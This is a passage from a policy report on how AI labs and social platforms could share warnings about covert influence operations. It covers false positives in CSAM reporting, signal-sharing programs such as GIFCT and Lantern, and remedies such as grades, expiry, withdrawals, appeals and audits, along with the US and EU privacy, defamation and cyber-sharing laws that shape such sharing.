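Reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) have had a similar problem. US companies that find apparent CSAM on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them, and filed 1,098,047 reports of possible CSAM. After people reviewed the matches, Amazon concluded that 4,376 were correct and 99.6% were false positives.

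The detector scanned "billions" of items, meaning at least two billion, so it wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent item in 1,800. Even so, nearly all its flags were wrong, because nearly all the items were innocent.

Amazon had chosen a loose matching threshold to avoid missing anything. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, describes how its reports were then misinterpreted. The reporting form had a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI", which companies used for several different things. In July 2025 NCMEC disclosed that it had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The *New York Times* interpreted this as a surge in AI-generated images, although none of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated material. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article.

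The misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg published an investigation in January 2026, which The Star reproduced as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). In a letter to NCMEC that day, Pfefferkorn still described all 380,000 reports as known abuse images. NCMEC then told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. The reports didn't include the files or their fingerprints, so NCMEC couldn't check them.

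NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and classed 1.1 million of them, all from Amazon, as containing no actionable information. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make its reports actionable, which may be true but doesn't explain why it sent so many.

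Amazon's errors caused NCMEC a lot of trouble and misled the public, but they probably harmed few individuals, because the reports contained no usable information about a suspect. A lab's warning about an influence operation would usually identify an account, so each error would affect a particular person.

Reports that do identify people can also contain too little information to use. According to The Washington Times (2026), police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports for lack of the information needed to open an investigation. In a New Mexico trial, officials called many of Meta's tips "trash" (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law, much as bankers blame examiners for defensive SARs.

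Complaints seem to improve reports. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley asked Meta, Amazon, TikTok and five other companies to explain their reporting. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* later quoted NCMEC as saying that all eight had worked with it to send more actionable reports. Grassley's committee wants credit, but NCMEC had been the companies' main critic, so its praise is fairly good evidence.

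### Who a detector would misjudge

Wrong flags would affect some chatbot users more than others. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity falls in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating texts, modifying code or creating a website. It said it therefore looks for patterns of behavior rather than judging single exchanges.

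A translator who turns political articles from Russian into Spanish makes the same requests as Dark Clark's operators did. A diaspora activist might do the same, writing in Chinese to ask for English posts about Beijing's policies and using a VPN for fear of surveillance. Campaign staff ask for 20 versions of a slogan and give them to volunteers, who post nearly identical text from their accounts on the same afternoon.

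Journalists have the same problem. Among the users OpenAI banned for apparent links to Chinese government entities, one asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticized the Chinese government. Another asked for daily summaries of news relevant to China, including the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Dalai Lama's birthday. An investigative reporter could easily ask the first question, and an editor at an exile newspaper might want the same daily summaries. OpenAI had other reasons to suspect these users, but a detector that looked only at the requests could not distinguish them from journalists.

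If half of the 120,000 wrong flags in the worked example fell on 2 million users who write about politics in Russian, Chinese or Persian through a VPN, 3% of that group would be wrongly flagged. A lab could still truthfully advertise its average error rate of 0.01%, although the rate for this group would be 300 times as high.

People an operation hires without revealing who runs it are the hardest to protect. If a platform looked for independent evidence about a researcher at the Social Research Center, it might find that the researcher shared the center's Page and helped run its accounts, and it would wrongly conclude that the researcher knew about the Russian operators. More evidence of the connection wouldn't correct this mistake, because the connection is real. The platform could instead close the center's Pages, tell the researchers who they had been working for, and leave their personal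 accounts alone.

### Terrorist content and a database of fingerprints

Platforms already share warnings about terrorism and child abuse, and they have had to deal with some of these errors. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images, videos and documents. A member that finds terrorist material can add its hash, and other members can compare it with what their users upload. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025.

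Each member decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so nothing is removed automatically. GIFCT had 39 members, including Anthropic, which joined in 2025 but is not on GIFCT's list of companies connected or connecting to the database. X, a founding member, left GIFCT, also in 2025.

Members can also comment on one another's hashes, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback. Nearly all of it agreed with the original label. Members didn't pick those hashes at random, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the other 98% are labeled correctly. Checking a label later may be impossible, because companies delete old content under their retention rules and nobody can rebuild an image from its hash. GIFCT gives this as one reason members remove hashes.

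The database has also grown in scope, from material by groups on a United Nations sanctions list to attackers' videos and, later, manifestos. Three-quarters of its labels for types of behavior now concern the glorification of terrorist acts. This is probably the hardest category to judge from a file alone, since a supporter and a human rights investigator might post the same clip. Civil society groups warned about the database's widening use and lack of transparency in CDT's *Civil society letter to Nick Rasmussen GIFCT* (2020). GIFCT has since worked with outside terrorism researchers on recommendations for greater accuracy and transparency, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

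A database of influence operations would be harder to scope than GIFCT's. GIFCT could start from a list of banned groups, while labs would be listing people who hide their identity to talk about politics.

### Lantern and warnings about accounts

Lantern, run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, is closer to what labs and platforms would need. Its members share web links, hashes, keywords and account details connected with the sexual exploitation of children. By the end of 2025 it had 31 member companies, three of them financial institutions. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* gives these figures for the year:

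| Measure | 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Signals shared | 983,602 |
| Of these, pieces of account information | 6,941 |
| Accounts that recipients acted against | 31,504 |
| Companies that shared signals | 15 |
| Companies that reported outcomes | 21 |
| Signals deleted | 44,210 |

A person must review each signal before uploading it. The recipient must then investigate for itself and may act only if it finds a violation of its own rules. For especially sensitive signals, such as those about children who abuse other children, the Tech Coalition arranges for the sender to share only with the company directly concerned. Labs could do the same with uncertain warnings, so that fewer companies see a wrong one.

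These rules address a concern that BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) raised before the launch. BSR, a consultancy hired by the Tech Coalition, expected most participants to verify signals by hand but warned that some might act on them automatically. Most of Lantern's members still read signals through a web interface, and only five use the automated connection. The Tech Coalition wants more members to switch, which would save labor but also make it easier to skip reading the signals.

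Lantern's published results don't include an error rate. The 44,210 deletions include both expired signals and signals that broke the sharing rules, so they aren't a count of mistakes. Companies acted against 102,082 accounts in 2024, according to Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, and fewer in 2025, even though more companies reported outcomes that year. Companies also shared less account information in 2025, which may explain part of the drop, and the Tech Coalition cautions that yearly changes also reflect how members track results.

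### How one suspicion turns into several

One bank's mistake can lead other banks to repeat it. Suppose the shop owner who made the two cash deposits is innocent and earned the money at a weekly market stall. The first bank never learns about the stall, closes the account and warns a second bank under Section 314(b). The second bank turns the owner away. A third bank asks both and learns that they have refused this customer. Refusing the owner again looks like an easy decision, even though all three banks are relying on the same two deposits. The owner can't correct the mistake because the banks don't have to disclose the warnings.

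The suspicion can also come from outside banking. In one Lantern case, Meta shared signals about a network that sold abuse material, and the payments company Block found and closed 18 connected Cash App accounts. Police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation with multiple arrests, so the warning seems to have been correct. A payments company could close an account just as quickly after a wrong warning. BSR's review of financial firms joining Lantern started from the premise that people need access to financial services to exercise many other rights.

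Suppose the lab in the worked example sends its flags to five platforms, and everyone flagged has an account on each. If each platform independently and wrongly confirms the flags on 1% of the innocent people, about 5% of them, or 5,900 people, lose at least one account. If each confirms 30%, about 83% do, or roughly 100,000 people. If each platform treats the others' removals as proof, the same people will tend to lose all five accounts. BSR pointed out that signals lose context when companies share them, and that the harm is worse when several companies act.

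Companies can avoid some of this by stating whether they found their own evidence. In another Lantern case, Meta's signals matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already banned. Those bans corroborated the signals because they came before Meta shared them. If a company bans an account in reliance on a shared signal, the next company should not count that ban as further evidence.

### Confidence grades and expiry dates

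The simplest remedy is for the sender to state how confident it is in each warning. Meta tried something like this with its age predictions. Its software sometimes concludes that a user who claims to be an adult is probably a child, and police complained that the resulting reports gave no reason for the prediction. Meta (2026) says in a letter to Grassley that since December 2025 it has marked reports where nothing in the conversation or profile supports the prediction.

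A grade is useful only if the recipient's system acts on it. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC introduced a category for less serious reports, which NCMEC was supposed to keep out of investigators' main queue. Meta says a coding error at NCMEC sent those reports there anyway until January 2026, and that fixing it cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching investigators by about 45%. This account comes from a letter in which Meta was defending its own record.

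Terms such as "high confidence" also mean different things at different companies. A lab could instead state its record, for example that platforms confirmed 80 of its last 100 warnings with the same confidence grade. That figure would be informative only if the platforms had checked the warnings independently. A lab that assigned high grades too readily would lower its own confirmation rate.

Expiry dates help even if nobody notices the error. If an email address drops off the list after six months unless the sender renews it, a wrongly listed person eventually gets off without having to know they were on it. Lantern already sets time limits, partly because BSR recommended them. The Tech Coalition also finds that old signals often describe activity companies have already dealt with, so deleting them loses little.

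Letting a warning expire doesn't restore an account that a platform has already closed. Early expiry also helps persistent operators such as the Stop News group. It would make sense to keep descriptions of tactics for years and personal details for months.

### Withdrawals

Amazon withdrew 1,093,671 reports after its review, so large-scale withdrawal is possible. This was probably easy because the reports contained nothing anyone could have acted on. A lab that withdrew a warning about a real account would have to reach every company that had received it, and those companies would have to find out what they had done in response.

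Lantern's current design would make that difficult. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, and afterwards the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and the type of signal. This helps privacy, but it leaves no central record of who needs to hear about a mistake. A better withdrawal notice would include the original warning's ID and indicate whether the warning was wrong or merely old. Recipients would have to record which warnings they relied on in each case, and reopen the case if a warning was wrong.

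Companies sometimes correct themselves in public. OpenAI had rated Stop News at Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, largely because of its supposed British partnerships, and lowered the rating in October 2025 after VIGINUM and others discredited those partnerships. The correction depended on outsiders examining public websites, and they could not have examined a private tip in the same way.

### Appeals

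Appeals can fix individual mistakes without fixing their cause. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police violence styled like the national police crest. Meta had wrongly added the image to a bank of banned pictures, which its software used to remove copies automatically. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, found that 215 users had appealed these removals and 98% had won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

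All those appeals went to one company, so it could have noticed the pattern. If five companies had used a shared list, each might have seen about 43 appeals without knowing about the rest. The company that decides an appeal should therefore report every reversal to the company that sent the warning. Meta later began testing a tool that uses successful appeals to find wrongly banned images, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. The same method would work between companies.

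People also need to know what they are appealing against. BSR warned that companies might not explain their decisions well enough for users to challenge them. Platforms have a reason to be vague, because a full explanation would reveal to a real operator how the lab caught them. Without mentioning the lab, a platform could say it suspects the account of hiding who runs it and ask the owner to show otherwise.

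An identity check would work well for a campaign volunteer, who can send identification, but badly for a dissident who posts under a false name to protect relatives at home. The dissident could reasonably refuse to send anyone a passport, and would then look guilty. Operators would appeal too, some with forged documents, so platforms can't restore everyone who complains. For pseudonymous accounts, review by someone who knows the community and its language would probably work better than an identity check.

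### Outside audits

Most wrongly flagged people will never appeal, and few could sue, since they wouldn't know a lab was involved. An auditor could find these cases by checking a random sample of warnings from scratch. A sample of 400 would easily be enough to tell a careful platform from one that trusts every tip. If 86% of a platform's removals are right, as in the careful version of the worked example, a sample that size would normally give a figure between about 83% and 89%.

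It is hard to decide which removals were right. Auditors would need to see the lab's chats and the platform's login records before either company deleted them. They could also contact a few account owners. In some cases they would have to record that they couldn't tell whether the removal was right.

Existing programs haven't gone this far. BSR recommended that Lantern look into third-party audits once it had matured, and the Tech Coalition replied in 2023 that it would explore whether privacy law allowed them. Its members now complete annual training and a compliance review, and BSR has examined particular risks, but neither measures how many signals are wrong. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) calls for reports on how companies handle errors, and warns that sharing usernames and links carries more risk of misidentification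 than sharing hashes. A program covering influence operations would share usernames from its first day, so it would need the audit by then.

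## What may a company disclose, and who is liable if it goes wrong?

When a lab warns Facebook about an operator, US privacy law probably allows it to share the operator's email address, but the lab may break the law if it forwards what the operator typed. The same law may prevent the lab from giving users' chats to an auditor, who would have to read some of them to check the lab's warnings.

### Chats and account records under US law

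The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies that carry or store people's messages may do with them. Its section *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (U.S. Code, 2010) forbids those that serve the public from knowingly giving the contents of a stored communication to "any person or entity", which includes companies such as Meta as well as government agencies such as the FBI.

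Contents include anything about a message's substance or meaning. Other customer information, such as a sign-up address, login time or card number, counts as a record. According to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, the Act's drafters saw a greater privacy interest in the content of stored emails than in account information. A more recent text of the section, in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2702*, therefore lets a company give records to people outside government, but a US agency can receive them only under an exception or through legal process such as a subpoena.

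If the Act applies to chatbots, a lab's evidence would divide like this:

| What the lab holds | Sending it to a platform | Volunteering it to a US agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email address, phone number, payment details, login addresses | Allowed | Only under an exception, such as consent or a risk of death |
| Prompts, drafts and uploaded files | Only under an exception | Only under an exception |
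| An investigator's summary of a chat | Probably the same as the chat | Probably the same as the chat |
| Posts the operators have published | Allowed | Allowed |

The rule in the third row is awkward for labs because the most revealing evidence in several cases came from work reports that operators asked a model to edit. A lab can't avoid the rule by paraphrasing the reports, since a paraphrase still conveys their meaning.

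The definition of a governmental entity in the US Stored Communications Act includes only US federal, state and local bodies. A lab could therefore voluntarily give an operator's email address to France's VIGINUM agency, but usually not to the FBI. The Act also doesn't stop a platform from passing on a record it received from a lab.

The Act entitles a person who wins a case to at least $1,000 in damages, although some appeals courts require proof of actual harm first. If a lab mistakenly sent platforms the chats of the 120,000 innocent people in the previous section's example, and all of them could collect the minimum, the lab would owe $120 million.

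### Does the Act cover chatbots?

The Act covers services that let people send and receive messages, such as email, and services that store or process data for the public, such as cloud storage. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot belongs in either category.

Several signs suggest that the Act covers chatbots. An article in Lawfare argues that Congress defined the covered services broadly so that the law would outlast the technology of 1986. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines New Terrain* reports that panelists at a law firm event agreed that many chatbots probably fit both categories. Stanford CIS (2026), a research center at Stanford Law School, examined an affidavit in which a Homeland Security agent cited the Act's rules when seeking ChatGPT data. The center took this as a sign that the agent, at least, thought the Act applied to OpenAI.

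The strongest counterargument is that a person who writes to ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI, rather than using it to carry a message to someone else as they would an email provider. A shop doesn't need the Act's permission to show someone an email that a customer sent it. The Act also protects content held by storage and processing services only if the company isn't allowed to look at it for other purposes, and many labs reserve the right to train models on chats. In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning to decide that the Act didn't protect content held by Snap and Meta, but the state's supreme court agreed to review that decision.

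On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California came close to the question in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had cited the Act as one reason to keep the shooter's chats sealed, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The judge decided only that OpenAI had failed to make its case for secrecy, so another company could still make a stronger case that the Act applies. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) interprets the finding more broadly, as a sign of how little protection users have.

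A firm ruling on whether the Act covers chatbots would create problems either way. If it does, labs would need an exception before sending platforms any chats. If it doesn't, labs could share chats with platforms freely, but nothing in the Act would stop them from volunteering the same chats to police. The ruling would also have effects beyond the Act, because its definitions shape other US rules on surveillance and cross-border access to data (Pervaiz, 2026).

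A careful lab would assume that the Act applies and look for an exception. One exception permits disclosure to protect the provider's own rights or property. It would fit a request for help in tracing people who keep evading the lab's bans, but less so a warning that mainly protects Facebook. Consent is a more promising exception. OpenAI argued in August 2026 that a user who sued over privacy had agreed to terms under which prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). If courts accept that argument, OpenAI could share an operator's chats even if the Act covers ChatGPT.

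### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't distinguish between chats and records in this way. An email address is personal data, and so is a prompt that someone can trace to a person. A company needs a legal basis for sharing either, and the most plausible one here is "legitimate interests", which requires three things:

1. **An interest.** The lab wants to stop people from misusing its model, and the platform wants to remove fake accounts. The regulation counts the recipient's interests as well as the sender's.
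2. **Necessity.** The lab must not be able to achieve the same thing reasonably well with less data. It could justify sending the domain and account names from the Burke Institute case much more easily than a year of the operators' chats.
3. **Balance.** The interest must not be outweighed by the rights of the people concerned, including what they could reasonably expect. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate an article wouldn't expect Meta to hear about it.

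The EU's Court of Justice limited this basis for sharing with police in a 2023 case about Meta. It said that a private company can't, in principle, treat helping law enforcement as its own legitimate interest, because that is unrelated to its business. Protecting a service from fake accounts is related to its business, so companies have a stronger legal basis for warning each other.

The biggest obstacle is the GDPR's ban on processing data that reveal political opinions. The ban has a short list of exceptions, and legitimate interests isn't one of them. The Court of Justice decided in 2022 that data can fall under the ban even if they reveal a protected fact only indirectly, so a list of accounts that a lab labels "pro-Kremlin" would probably be covered. The operators may not believe what they post, but the list will also include some innocent people who do, and the lab can't tell in advance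 which ones they are.

One exception covers opinions that people have manifestly made public themselves. A platform could rely on this exception when sending a lab public posts to trace, but a draft in a private chat isn't public. European law therefore makes it easier for a platform to send a lab seed accounts than for a lab to send a platform the chats behind them. A lab could reduce the problem by describing behavior instead of views. For example, it could report that one person wrote posts for six accounts and leave out the posts themselves.

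European law also restricts accusations of crime. Companies may generally process data about criminal offenses only under official control or where a law authorizes it. An allegation of hacking may therefore need more legal support in Europe than an allegation of running fake personas, even though US law makes the hacking allegation easier to share.

The GDPR also requires a company that obtains someone's data from elsewhere to tell that person, normally within a month. A platform can delay this if telling the person would seriously undermine the investigation, but it would struggle to justify never telling someone it has already cleared. People can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

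Sending data outside the EU needs a separate justification. US companies can join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, under which the European Commission accepts that they protect data adequately. The Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors. A first legal challenge to the current one failed in September 2025, but the challenger appealed. Companies that haven't joined can use standard contracts approved by the Commission. A lab's European branch would probably need one to warn Telegram, which has its headquarters in Dubai.

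An operator's VPN can determine which rules a lab follows. If a Russian operator connects through a server in Germany, the lab may handle the account as a European one, with all the restrictions above, until an investigator works out where the operator is.

### What labs tell their users

OpenAI's privacy policy was the most explicit of the three main labs' policies in 2025. It listed "industry peers" among those who might receive personal data, including information about how someone used the service, for reasons such as violations of OpenAI's terms, fraud, and public safety.

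Anthropic's policy referred more generally to "third parties". It allowed disclosure to protect someone's health or safety, to prevent fraud, and to enforce commitments users had made, which would include its ban on influence operations. Google's company-wide policy allowed sharing outside Google to enforce its terms, to deal with fraud or security problems, and to protect the public from harm.

All three policies were probably broad enough to permit a warning about a confirmed operator. They offered much less support for sharing data about people a lab only suspects, because most of the reasons they listed for sharing depend on a violation or a danger. None specified what another company may do with the data, how long it may keep them, or how users can correct a mistake.

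A clause that few people read is also weak consent. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users who say that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their chats and that employees of outside companies review millions of them. Whether or not the users win, the case suggests that people can be surprised by sharing that a company believes it has disclosed. A lab could avoid some of that surprise by stating plainly that it may send the account details of suspected covert operators to social platforms.

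When a company builds its own app on a lab's model, its contract with the lab often has a confidentiality clause. If a state-linked operator uses that app, the lab would need a contract that lets it pass on what it learns, or it would have to ask the app's owner to send the warning.

### Who could sue

Suppose a lab tells a platform that one of the Social Research Center's hired writers is a Russian operative, and the platform closes the writer's account. The writer could sue the lab for defamation. In the US, the writer would generally have to show that the lab made a false statement of fact, was at least careless in making it, and harmed the writer's reputation. A private email to one recipient counts as making the statement.

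The lab would have some defenses. Many US states protect honest communications between parties with a common interest in the subject, unless the sender knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. The lab could also assert only what it can prove, such as that an email address belongs to an account that translated six of the center's articles. It usually can't prove that the person behind the account works for Russian intelligence.

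Labels can also create liability. In 2023, a US appeals court ruled that the security company Malwarebytes had used words factual enough for a competitor to sue over when it classed the competitor's programs as "malicious" and a "threat", but the court treated the vaguer label "potentially unwanted program" as an opinion. A sharing system that offered only "state operation" or "not state operation" would push investigators toward the riskier kind of label.

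A real operator is less likely to sue, because the case could expose the operation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin did. In 2021 he sued Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, in London for linking him to the Wagner Group. The court threw out the claim in 2022 after Prigozhin's lawyers withdrew, and later that year he admitted founding Wagner. Higgins still had legal costs of around £70,000, by his own estimate. A large lab could easily afford that, but a small platform or research group might stay out of a sharing scheme to avoid the risk.

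Claims for breach of contract or privacy look weaker in the US. A user could argue that the lab broke its privacy policy, but OpenAI's terms have capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. The traditional claim for revealing private facts usually requires wide publicity, so a private tip carries less risk than a published report that names someone.

The platform is in a stronger legal position than the lab. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents US courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and courts have applied this to decisions to remove posts and accounts. It also protects good-faith restrictions on material the platform finds objectionable. So the writer would probably lose a case against the platform, even though the platform's decision did the damage.

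Section 230 protects a lab much less, because the lab wrote the warning itself. One clause protects companies that give others "the technical means" to block objectionable material. A machine-readable blocklist might qualify, but a written accusation probably would not. An earlier ruling in the Malwarebytes case held that the clause doesn't protect a company that blocks a rival for anticompetitive reasons. Section 230 also doesn't affect the Stored Communications Act, so it can't protect a lab that violates that act by sharing chats.

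Free riding is more tempting because the lab bears most of the legal risk as well as the cost of investigating. Section 314(b) protects banks from that risk when they share information. Labs and platforms could partly solve this problem by contract, with the platform agreeing to cover the lab's costs if someone sues over a warning that the lab sent carefully and the platform failed to check.

European users have more ways to challenge the platform. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must tell users why it restricted their account and which facts it relied on, and offer them an internal appeal and access to an outside dispute body. It doesn't always have to say who reported them. A lab's suspicion alone would probably not be a sufficient reason, which is another argument for the platform to check its own records first.

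Companies can also face lawsuits for staying silent. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack, and did not alert police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized. The British Columbia government and others are suing for negligence, CP24 reports. In another case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the user planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

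These suits concern violence, and a court is much less likely to find a duty to warn anyone about fake comments on electricity bills. But labs' lawyers will also consider what the rulings could mean for other kinds of misuse. If the plaintiffs win, labs would have reason to report more of everything, including weak suspicions about influence operations, much as banks report more when they fear a fine.

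### What CISA 2015 protects

CISA 2015, the cyber threat sharing law, solves most of these problems for hacking. It lets companies share a "cyber threat indicator" with one another or the government for a "cybersecurity purpose", even if another law would forbid it. That includes the Stored Communications Act, so a company can share part of a private message if the message qualifies as an indicator.

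A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as:

- scanning a system for weaknesses;
- a way of defeating a security control or exploiting a flaw;
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in;
- remote control of hacked computers;
- the harm an incident caused, including what data the attacker took.

The list ends with any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, as long as the law doesn't otherwise forbid disclosing it. A cybersecurity purpose means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability.

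Before sharing, a company has to remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. If an operator sends a school secretary a fake login page, the company can share the page's address and the operator's email address, but would normally delete the secretary's name. The company doesn't have to delete personal details it doesn't know about.

Privacy advocates objected to the law from the start. *A Survey of Digital Privacy Rights Under CISA* (2015) argues that Congress would have to overhaul or repeal the law to give digital information full protection under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspectors general's reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the law, but those reviews cover government agencies and show little about what companies send one another.

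The Act gives three main protections to companies that follow its rules. Nobody can sue them for sharing or receiving the indicator. Competitors that exchange indicators don't violate antitrust law by doing so. Information that a company gives the government under the Act is exempt from public records laws. The Act doesn't require companies to share information or to act on a warning.

However, the liability shield covers only the exchange of information. If a platform closes an innocent person's account because of an indicator, it still has to rely on Section 230 or its terms of service for its defense. The antitrust exemption also doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, or sharing prices or customer lists under the pretext of security.

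### Would influence-operation data qualify?

The law's definition of a threat requires a danger to the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. It excludes protected speech and anything that only breaches a consumer service's terms. Together, these limits leave out most of what labs know about influence operations.

In security law, the "integrity" of information normally means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. Posting a lie from one's own account does neither, which weakens the argument that fake accounts meet the requirement of danger to a system by damaging the integrity of information on a platform. The First Amendment may be a smaller obstacle than it looks, because the Supreme Court has said that foreigners abroad have no rights under it. But Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda, and a lab may not know where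 an operator is.

The exclusion for terms-of-service violations is probably the hardest to get around. Platforms ban fake personas mainly through their own rules, so under this law a covert political persona typically counts only as a violation of those rules.

The table applies the definitions to evidence from the cases described earlier and to a few related examples. No court has ruled on any of these items.

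| Evidence | Would CISA 2015 cover it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen login for a real person's account | Probably | Someone is using the account without permission |
| Fake login page that collects passwords | Yes | It tricks a legitimate user into letting an attacker in |
| Flaw that "Stop News" used to add articles to British websites | Yes | The operators changed the sites without permission |
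| Code that automates logins across platforms | Perhaps | It depends on whether the code defeats a security check |
| VPN address used to get around a lab's ban on Russia | Doubtful | The ban may be a security control, or only a term of service |
| Work report on hiding coordination from Facebook | Doubtful | It describes how to avoid detection, but not how to break into anything |
| Forged complaint meant to get a dissident's account restricted | Doubtful | It could make the account unavailable, but through the platform's own decision |
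| Email address imitating a school authority in Lima | Doubtful | It deceives the reader, but gives no access to a system |
| Invented persona, or 20 personas sharing one login | Probably not | It breaks the platform's rules and nothing else |
| Domain of a front organization | Probably not | The operators own the site |
| Comments, hashtags and images | No | They are speech |

A login shared by 20 personas is the strongest evidence against an influence operation, but sharing it gets no liability protection here unless someone stole the login. A lab could still share it, since the Stored Communications Act lets companies exchange records such as logins. However, the lab would not be immune from suits over the disclosure, including defamation suits.

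Some operations, such as the 2016 theft and release of the Democratic Party's emails, combine hacking and influence. Under CISA 2015, a company could share the addresses of the servers that the hackers used, but it would need another legal basis to share information about the fake "hacktivist" who promoted the stolen files. A single report covering both would be easier to defend if the sender marked which parts it considered cyber threat indicators.

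Congress could widen the law's definitions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law doesn't specifically address AI. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that the current wording could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that lawmakers should add things like distillation attacks. Labs would presumably welcome that, but adding influence operations would be far more controversial, as the fight over renewing the law suggests.

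### A law that keeps expiring

The law first lapsed in September 2025. Congress revived it that November, let it lapse again briefly at the end of January 2026, then extended it to September 30. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) adds that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office want a long-term renewal. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that Congress instead passed another stopgap, which moved the expiry date to December 11.

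On December 8, three days before that deadline, House leaders released a spending bill that would keep the government open until March 19, 2027, and extend CISA 2015 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would replace December 11 with March 19 in the existing stopgap. Neither chamber had voted on the bill when Matishak wrote.

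Few lawmakers oppose the law itself. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, demands an amendment in return for a long-term renewal. He says the amendment would stop the government from "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters" to restrict speech, Roll Call reports. Gary Peters, the committee's ranking Democrat, has sponsored two bills to renew the law until 2035, one of which would retroactively protect companies that shared information during the 2025 lapse. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved its own long-term bill.

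In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension of the information sharing law in the annual defense bill. The House version contains one and the Senate version doesn't, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The Trump administration also wants a straightforward renewal. Prospects may improve in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to replace Paul as chair, co-sponsored one of Peters's bills.

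Information companies shared while the law was in force stays protected after it lapses, but anything they share during a gap is not protected. That makes CISA 2015 an unreliable basis for a new exchange between labs and platforms, even for the minority of data it covers. It also makes this a bad time to ask for an amendment about propaganda. Paul's objection is already about government influence over social media, and a definition that included political personas would give him a much stronger argument.

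### Antitrust

Competitors that exchange information can break antitrust law if they use it to fix prices, divide customers or shut out a rival. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014) that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is typically technical and very different from prices, costs or production plans.

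The same reasoning should apply to a list of fake accounts. A warning that 20 personas share a login doesn't reveal what a lab charges or when it will release its next model. Many labs and platforms also don't compete with each other, though Google, Meta and SpaceX each own a leading chatbot and a social platform. But the statement covers cyber threats, and a company's lawyers can't be sure the agencies would extend it to propaganda.

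The bigger risk comes from agreeing on what to do with the information. If six companies share evidence and each decides for itself whether to close an account, the arrangement looks like security cooperation. But if they agree that a ban at one means a ban at all six, someone they exclude could call it a boycott. The claimant would still have to show harm to competition, which is difficult for one banned user but easier for a business, such as a marketing agency wrongly identified as a propaganda contractor.

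X's lawsuit over advertising shows how an accusation can end an industry initiative before any court has ruled. The World Federation of Advertisers launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to set common standards for keeping ads away from harmful content. In August 2024, X sued the federation and major advertisers, accusing them of an illegal boycott over X's moderation policies, and the federation shut GARM down within days.

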